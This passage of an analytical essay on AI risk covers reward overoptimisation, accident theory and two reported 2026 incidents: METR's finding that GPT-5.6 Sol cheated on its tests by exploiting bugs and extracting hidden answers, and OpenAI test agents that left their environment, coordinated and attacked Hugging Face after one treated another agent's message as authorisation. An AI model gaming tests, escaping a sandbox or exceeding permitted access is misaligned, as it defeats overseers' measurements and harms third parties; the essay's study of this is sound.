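where "var" is the variance, the usual measure of spread. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts value from score. If value and error have equal variances, the fraction is a half, and an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the error's variance is three times as large, the expected true value is 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, interpret the formula as a division of effort, in which selection works partly on the true value and partly on the noise, in proportion to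 their variances.

In this model, a high score overstates the true value on average but is never harmful, because the expected true value keeps rising with the score. This is because a normal distribution thins out quickly. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that an observation at least four standard deviations above the average has less than a 1% chance of being five or more above it. An enormous error is so unlikely that a very high score usually comes from a fairly large error and a fairly large true value together.

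That changes if enormous errors are less rare. In the model with equal variances, both set to 1, the scorer could also have a flaw that adds 10 points to one output in 10,000, regardless of quality. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is exact up to rounding.

| Score | Expected true value, normal errors only | Expected true value with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
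| 7 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Up to a score of 6, the flaw has little effect, and an engineer who checked the outputs would see quality rise almost as the simple formula predicts. At a score of 8, nearly every output got that score because of the flaw. These outputs are worse than average, because an output that gets 10 extra points from the flaw and still scores only 8 must otherwise be poor.

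A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when the error in a score has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns the expected true value to that of an output picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

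Developers usually try to limit gaming by penalising a model for drifting too far from how it behaved before the training. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty is not guaranteed to work if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly so. A model could then behave almost exactly as before, occasionally produce a hugely overrated output, and so raise its average score without limit.

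"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the system ends up no better or worse than it was without optimisation. The outcome can be worse only if the error depends on the true value, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm can then be unlimited. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that it was never plausible to assume the error is independent of the true value, because people worry about measures that behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors seem to violate the assumption. Some dependent errors are harmless, so this doesn't show that the danger is greater than the model implies. But until someone measures a particular system's errors, we can conclude little about it from either result. Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source scoring models and found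 them consistent with light tails.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second program trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, the experimenters used one large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its output, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked how the gold score changed.

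It rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores went on rising. For best-of-n selection the curve was

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard statistical measure of how far the system's outputs have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on selections from up to 60,000, so it made a real prediction. Larger reward models and more data both helped.

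The gold score could not have fallen if the reward model's errors had been independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality also declines under methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The average reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a measure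 of how well the model did the task stayed close to zero. Because the researchers deliberately made the reward gameable, the experiment shows that reward can rise with almost no improvement at the task, but not how often this happens.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much human feedback would help. In their model, which fitted experiments with a large reward model again standing in for people, the achievable gain grows roughly as

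√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is how far developers let the system move from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't add real quality and may start to exploit errors. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. On this simplified formula, a team limited by its 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double its gain. Aouad and colleagues assume that the team chooses in advance which answers to compare, so the result doesn't cover fresh ratings of whatever the optimised system starts to produce.

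Optimising an imperfect measure doesn't always reduce true quality. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that adds the same number of points to every answer. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so choosing answers by score does no damage. He also cites work in which true quality rose steadily, fell at once, or fell and then recovered, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the measure's errors favour behaviour that the system can produce.

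### GPT-5.6 Sol and the tests it gamed

These experiments mostly used small models and artificial rewards. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested with the same software.

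METR defines cheating as improving results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would face. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If METR leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. If METR counts them as successes, the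 estimate is more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on GPT-5.6 Sol alone. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR's definition mentions only behaviour, so a deflationist can accept the finding as it stands. It should worry them because developers and regulators use tests like these to decide what a system may safely do, and the system's high scores partly reflected flaws in the test.

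### Would early tests catch it?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that games its objective in dangerous ways would be stopped early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, and a system that takes commands too literally would fail long before that. Narayanan and Kapoor know about the boat race, but they expect systems that pursue a single score over a long period in the open world to be more ineffective than dangerous.

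This is a good argument against the paperclip maximiser, at least the version in which a machine misreads an instruction and takes over the world. It also fits most of the known examples, such as the boat, which failed too obviously for anyone to have put it to practical use. METR likewise found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, much of which was quite overt.

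But an early test is itself a measure, and a system can pass it for the wrong reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in the same essay. A tool sold by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which predicts sepsis very well in old records but is no use for warning a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a screening system, in use by 2019, that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as healthier than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Neither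 system behaved strangely enough for its owners to stop it at the first trial.

A system that behaves well at low stakes may behave badly under greater pressure. In the table above, checks on outputs that scored 4 or 6 would have given no warning of what happened at 8. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about failures at extremes, which are harder to anticipate than ordinary noise because they involve a sharp change as a system scales up. Hadshar cites an experiment in which more capable programs with a faulty reward strayed further from what their designers intended, sometimes very suddenly.

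If developers train away every instance of gaming they notice, the gaming that remains will tend to be the kind they don't notice, even if the model has no intention to hide it. METR says it might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

Social media ranking is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, who raise it themselves while discussing competition between companies rather than misalignment. A feed typically ranks posts by how likely people are to click, watch or reply, which is at best a rough measure of what is good for them. Such systems succeeded commercially and reached billions of users. Narayanan and Kapoor write that market forces were arguably not enough to bring the companies' revenue into line with the public benefit, and that regulators were slow to act. They explain that a car crash can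 be traced to the car's maker, whereas it is extremely hard to attribute a social harm to a feed, and the research remains contested.

The case of social media ranking shows that early testing filters out harmful systems only if failures are visible and somebody can trace them to the system. It doesn't show that ranking did enormous damage, because the research is contested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some future uses of AI will be more like social media than like transport, and they call for gathering evidence early. I think this concession limits their objection to visible, traceable failures, such as an AI system stealing paperclips.

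### From gaming to catastrophe

When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, no known case of specification gaming had been catastrophic. She explains that such a case would be unusual because the error would have to be subtle enough for people to deploy the system where the stakes were high, and then extreme after deployment.

To be catastrophic, the result would also have to be much worse than having no system at all. This could happen if improving the measure takes resources away from things it omits. Gao and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a measure that omits some of what people care about can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited losses. For example, a program that assigns a hospital's nurses to shorten recorded waiting times could keep moving them from wards where managers record nothing, and each further minute saved would harm the patients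 there more. To cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe, a system with a faulty measure would have to control something nearly everyone depends on, such as food or power.

Even then the loss might be temporary, because people who notice a bad measure can change it. The boat did nothing to stop OpenAI from rewriting its reward. The loss could last longer if a system worked around attempts to correct it, but that would be goal-like behaviour, and a system that games a measure won't necessarily behave that way. Hadshar found the evidence for gaming less speculative than the evidence that training gives systems persistent unwanted goals.

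Krakovna and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a program that directs traffic might score better by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach, thereby changing the preferences it is supposed to serve. Selecting programs by their score could produce this behaviour without producing any tendency to resist correction, and the people who ought to object would be the drivers whose preferences had shifted.

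Otherwise, the loss is permanent only if the damage becomes irreversible before anyone notices it, or if people keep using the system after they notice. Social media is a modest precedent for the second case. While critics were blaming recommendation algorithms for many social problems, competition from TikTok pushed rival companies to rely on them more.

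## Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

Unintended harm can come from a faulty measure, but also from small faults that combine or from parts that all work as designed but interact badly. Sociologists and engineers were studying such accidents decades before the current worries about AI, mostly in nuclear power stations, aircraft and chemical plants, and their theories all apply to machines without minds.

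### Normal accidents

The best-known theory of these accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. *Normal Accidents* argues that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent.

Perrow charted industries and organisations by two properties. The first is interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately see or understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that a failure spreads from one part to the next faster than people can step in.

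| | Simple (linear) interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A university is complex, and its departments often affect one another in unexpected ways, but there is usually time to sort out the problems. When a dam is failing, everyone understands what is happening but has no time to respond. Operators of a nuclear power station may face a fault they don't understand and have no time to work out. Perrow thought that managers of such complex, tightly coupled systems also face contradictory demands. Tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

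Perrow argued against the usual remedy of adding warnings and backups, saying that each addition makes the system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites a reactor in Michigan where, in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

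Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and called them high-reliability organisations. They credited the good records to plenty of backups, constant learning from near misses, a culture of reliability at every level, and leaders who gave safety the same priority as performance. If they are right, good management can overcome the conditions that Perrow thought made accidents inevitable.

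Dulac and colleagues reply that these examples don't test Perrow's theory, because the systems aren't tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors with few links between them, which leaves time to correct mistakes. A carrier's crew can delay or divert flights, at least in peacetime. Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts, and they can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink. This seems right for most industrial systems. However, companies often build complex, tightly coupled systems because they are more efficient, so somebody has to be willing to give up some of that efficiency to simplify them or loosen their links.

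The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls, although the case had looked favourable to high-reliability theory because no American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident and the armed forces had every reason to be careful. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

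Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. A defender of high-reliability theory can answer that the officer did stop the fighters, and a record of near misses will often fit both theories. Still, a careful organisation had failed to foresee how its own alarms would interact.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the regulators the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the events. The sequence below follows the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

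At 2.32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account.

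Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms rarely hold many contracts at once, so at 2.41 they began selling too, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. Too few long-term investors were willing to buy, so the firms' computers kept trading the same contracts with each other. In 14 seconds the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

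All this trading raised the volume, and the selling program sold faster when volume rose. Nine percent of volume is about one contract in eleven, so if each contract the program sold led to a dozen trades within the minute, its own sales would keep speeding it up.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. The paper found that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it.

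Other safeguards did harm. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after a sudden price move. Each pause was sensible on its own, but so many firms paused or withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled those trades after the market closed. The Dow Jones index, which had dropped nearly 1,000 points, ended the day down 348. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably do little to keep markets from serving their purpose.

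The crash was close to what Perrow called a normal accident. The selling program met its 9% target, much as the CoastRunners boat hit the targets in its game, and the other firms' programs mostly followed their instructions too.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A simpler fault disrupted trading one morning at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already traded, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

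In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, and no second technician checked the installation. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

From 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't normally read such messages. After the market opened at 9.30, the eighth server kept sending orders that other traders had already filled, because it no longer received the count of filled orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. To try to stop it, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15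 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

Perrow would probably have classed this as a component failure, not a normal accident, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented it. But the attempted repair went wrong for the reasons Perrow gave, since the staff didn't understand the fault and had no time to study it. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to the software sending the orders. Someone had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

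### What AI changes

Neither failure involved a system that learns. Trading programs were already much faster than people, so AI speeds up trading less than it speeds up ordinary office work. In offices, someone used to have to read something and reply before a payment was approved, a supplier got an answer or a network's settings were changed. That delay kept many organisations loosely coupled, and AI agents remove it.

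AI also makes failures harder to diagnose. Knight's engineers could have found and deleted the old code, but an LLM's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and no single line contains the fault. Diagnosis can be slow even when AI isn't involved. Regulators took nearly five months to explain the 36-minute flash crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which the regulators had missed.

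LLMs also increase the number of connections between systems. Older programs could exchange data only in formats their engineers had agreed on. An LLM can act on an email, a web page or another program's output, so it can link systems whose designers never planned to connect them.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that engineers can control such systems in many ways, such as designing them to fail safely, stopping them automatically at set thresholds, giving each one only the access it needs and making its actions reversible. They admit that people will be constantly tempted to let AI do whole jobs from end to end, but they expect the risk of losing control to discourage this. Their argument is persuasive for risks that managers can see, but the Power Peg fault was in Knight Capital's systems for seven years without its managers knowing.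 However, AI might also help to find hidden faults, and a program that read those 97 emails could have saved the firm.

### Common-cause failure

Backups protect a system only if they don't all fail together. A common-cause failure is the simultaneous failure of several systems because they share a component. Engineers often estimate its likelihood with the beta-factor model. Suppose each of n systems fails with probability p when someone needs it, and a share b of those failures comes from the common part. Then

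chance that all fail together ≈ b × p + ((1 − b) × p)ⁿ

The second term soon becomes negligible, leaving about b × p. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Number of systems | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a common part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0010 |

Once a second system is in place, adding eight more barely reduces the chance of a joint failure. With three or more systems, cutting b to 0.01 would make a joint failure about ten times less likely. The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables either every system or none. It is also hard to estimate b before anything has gone wrong.

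Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software meant to protect computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The update channel reaches millions of machines at once, so engineers can use it to repair them overnight but can also break them by mistake.

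AI could raise b because many products run on the same few models. Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

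The 60% figure is a good reason not to treat a second model as an independent check on the first. It isn't an estimate of b, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Exam questions are also a poor guide to failures in a power station.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on a few AI models, they might take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. In January 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, described a fault in July 2024 after which about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared at once, because protective equipment at many sites reacted in the same way to a series of voltage dips. The grid coped, and no AI system made any of the decisions, but the growth of AI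 is adding data centres.

Narayanan and Kapoor are generally optimistic about accidents, but they make a related exception for a company so large that its failure might cause civilisation to collapse. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They regard the concentration of power as the bigger problem in that case, and recommend decentralisation.

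### Which accident could be existential?

Exchanges can cancel trades, and engineers can restart a grid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but recovery is still possible. An accident might be that bad if electricity and food supplies failed across a continent. An existential accident would have to do irreversible damage to people nearly everywhere.

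AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* suggests that AI could help produce new weapons or hazardous technologies that somebody then uses in error. One example would be a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory. As with deliberate attacks, the argument needs evidence that any pathogen could prevent recovery.

Nuclear weapons are the main candidate for an accident of this kind, because they already exist, and a launched missile can't be called back and takes about half an hour to fly between continents. Warning systems have failed before. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens at the American air defence command. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds led a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles.

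Here too a backup can create a new danger. In the 1960s the United States kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 the bomber on duty crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan points out that if it had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, it would have looked to commanders much like an attack.

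AI could become a common cause of failure in warning systems that are meant to check each other. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites and ground radar, before it treats a warning as real. This works as long as the two rarely fail together, which in the beta-factor model means that b, the share of failures with a common cause, is small. If one AI program interpreted both sets of data, or two programs used the same underlying model, b would rise, and commanders would still see two confirmations. This danger is hypothetical, since states keep such arrangements secret, and a good program might equally well reduce false alarms. But the danger doesn't depend on the program wanting anything, because an incoherent error would do as much harm as a deliberate one.

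In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the information on which that decision is based. Petrov could doubt the satellite warning because he knew something about how the satellites worked and what an attack should look like. A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only a program's conclusion has much less basis for doubting it.

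People disagree about whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. About three billion would survive, and they might or might not be able to rebuild.

### Races to deploy

Competition may push companies and governments to use AI before it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem with a known solution. They point to fire safety in American garment factories, and to meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. In each industry, companies neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the race goes away" once regulation makes companies bear that cost. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on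 safety, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This comparison covers only four companies (Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla), but Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think that poor safety contributed to the failures of Cruise and Uber.

Knight Capital is a harder case for regulation, because the firm bore a huge loss itself and so already had the incentive that regulation is supposed to create. A rule requiring firms like Knight to control the risks of automated trading had applied since July 2011. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading, and it fixed only that particular fault. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a defective certificate of compliance. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the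 rule. Neither the rule nor the prospect of ruin prevented the accident, because nobody had noticed the hazard.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that Knight wasn't in a race, and that regulators do learn. After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced five-minute trading pauses for any share in the scheme whose price moved 10% within five minutes. But regulators usually learn from past accidents, and Grey and Segerie observe that nobody could learn from an existential one.

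Narayanan and Kapoor argue that although countries have no common regulator, they have little reason to race, because a country that neglects safety mostly harms itself. They note that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. The comparison is broadly fair, even though fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders. However, they exclude military AI from their analysis and agree that it is a concern, so their argument doesn't cover the accident most likely to be existential. A nuclear-armed state that takes longer to check a warning may fear losing its missiles before it can use them, and no domestic safety rule can remove that fear. Rivals can still agree to slow things down, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both.

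## A dispute over how to describe the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Many people described this as something like a revolt, although nobody thought that Knight Capital's trading software had turned against its owners. Others described the intrusion as a badly run test. Both groups had much the same evidence, so we can compare their accounts to see how much depends on words that imply the agents had minds.

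*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. The agents were taking a test made up of hacking puzzles. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had caught gaming its tests in June.

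### Two descriptions

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold these events as a chapter of history. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, he described three agent "civilizations" that rose and fell, "brave comrades", and an AI "delighted" by the "underground brotherhood" it had built. Venkatesh Rao adds, in an essay written with AI assistance, that Patel compared the agent that started the main message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander.

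Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, rejects this kind of story in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. He says OpenAI switched off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them tasks with no solution, left them a way to reach the internet and then failed to monitor them. Other critics agree with much of this. Axios quotes several critics of Patel, including the economist Christian Catalini, who says the agents had no evil intent and were solving the kind of problem developers had repeatedly trained them on. In an opinion piece for VUB, a university in Brussels, the mathematician Ann Dooms blames a scoring system that let undesirable actions raise the agents' scores unnoticed.

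Salvaggio calls a group of such agents a "stochastic flock", meaning many stochastic parrots at once. He starts from the fact that developers now train models by rewarding text that leads to answers a program can check. He thinks this favours words like "perhaps", which open up further lines of text, over words that close them down, because a model that keeps writing is more likely to reach a reward. If a task has no answer, the model goes on producing new approaches, and one of them may be to look for the answer somewhere it shouldn't. If OpenAI runs the same model a thousand times, many copies will arrive at similar approaches. Since the training also encouraged cooperation, it is unsurprising that the agents left each other notes.

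Salvaggio accepts that the agents' behaviour was goal-like, and he explains it without mentioning a wish to escape. He avoids words like "swarm" and "hivemind" because he thinks they suggest a mind and so make the system seem scarier than it is, but he adds that what the system does is still worth worrying about.

### What happened

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his essay but took no part in the investigation, told Axios that it was "extremely hard to talk about what went on" without anthropomorphising. This is hard, but possible for most of the disputed words.

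| Word | What the records show | What the word adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Agents asked others that had little computing budget left to run risky experiments, and some of those agents then ran them. | Very little |
| Sacrifice | Some agents ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to produce information for others. | That the agent lost something it cared about |
| Civilisation | Agents developed shared conventions, and later agents took up conventions that earlier ones had left behind. | A people with a history |
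| Excitement | Exclamations appear in the reasoning that agents wrote out as they worked. | A feeling |

The two sides can agree on the middle column. "Sacrifice" is the most misleading of the four words, because several of the agents had already written that they would probably fail anyway. Axios quotes "Sacrifice rational" from one agent's log. The report by Wijk and colleagues includes the words just before it, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

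Wijk and colleagues use mental words too. They write that the attack seemed "primarily motivated" by learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than by stealing the answers. They base this claim on what the agents wrote and did. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the investigation, that learning about the scoring program was the most common reason for joining in the agents' written reasoning. One of the main coordinating agents also seems to have dropped the attack after others failed to find any link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. The distinction matters in practice because a company that thinks the agents wanted the answers will guard the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), written a month before the investigators reported, said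 that the agents were after the answers.

Fortune also called the attack a plot of the AI's "own creation". Rao separates the claims this phrase combines. There is no evidence that the agents invented an ultimate goal, since they were still trying to pass the test. But they clearly made their own plans, and to some extent organised themselves.

The evidence itself may be skewed. The investigators had too much text to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it, and these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Some of the human drama in Patel's account may therefore have come from the evidence rather than from Patel.

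The harm to Hugging Face, which lost data and called in the FBI, is the same however the intrusion is described. Casey Newton writes in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that a company whose servers are under attack probably won't care at that moment whether the attacker is sentient.

### Why it happened

Salvaggio is right about the impossible tasks. He reports that no model has ever solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 puzzles, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those. Wijk and colleagues give a higher estimate, that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the test requires. They agree that an impossible task pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

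He is less accurate about the safeguards when he writes that OpenAI turned off all of the safety mechanisms. According to Wijk and colleagues, it turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model was a "helpful-only" version, one trained to comply with any request. This factual disagreement matters because if OpenAI had removed every restraint, we could learn little from the attack about models that still have some. In fact, the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of the test, but they carried it out anyway.

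The flock argument also accounts well for the agents' shared mistake. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the puzzles. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had got their answers. It didn't, and they could have got full marks by submitting them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to fool this nonexistent check. This roughly matches Salvaggio's warning that running a thousand agents can mean making one mistake a thousand times, much as different models often share the same wrong answers.

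It is less clear that we can explain the agents' behaviour while ignoring what their messages said. Rao cites an example from OpenAI's report, in which an agent had reasoned that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated the message as authorisation. Its training hadn't changed. Salvaggio can accept this, because he holds that the text a model writes *is* its reasoning. But if so, the content of the text is one of the causes of the behaviour, and training alone doesn't explain it.

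The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives an even shorter description. In a criticism of Patel quoted by Axios, he says that agents simply follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope". The analogy fits agents that get round obstacles, but it fits less well with those that gave up what remained of their own chances so that others might pass. It could still hold if training had made agents tend to help one another. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but their agreement with OpenAI didn't allow them to investigate this, so training is a plausible cause that nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed. Seth's objection is to claims of machine consciousness and doesn't depend on the analogy. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, his paper on the subject, treats goal-directed planning as a matter of what a system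 can do.

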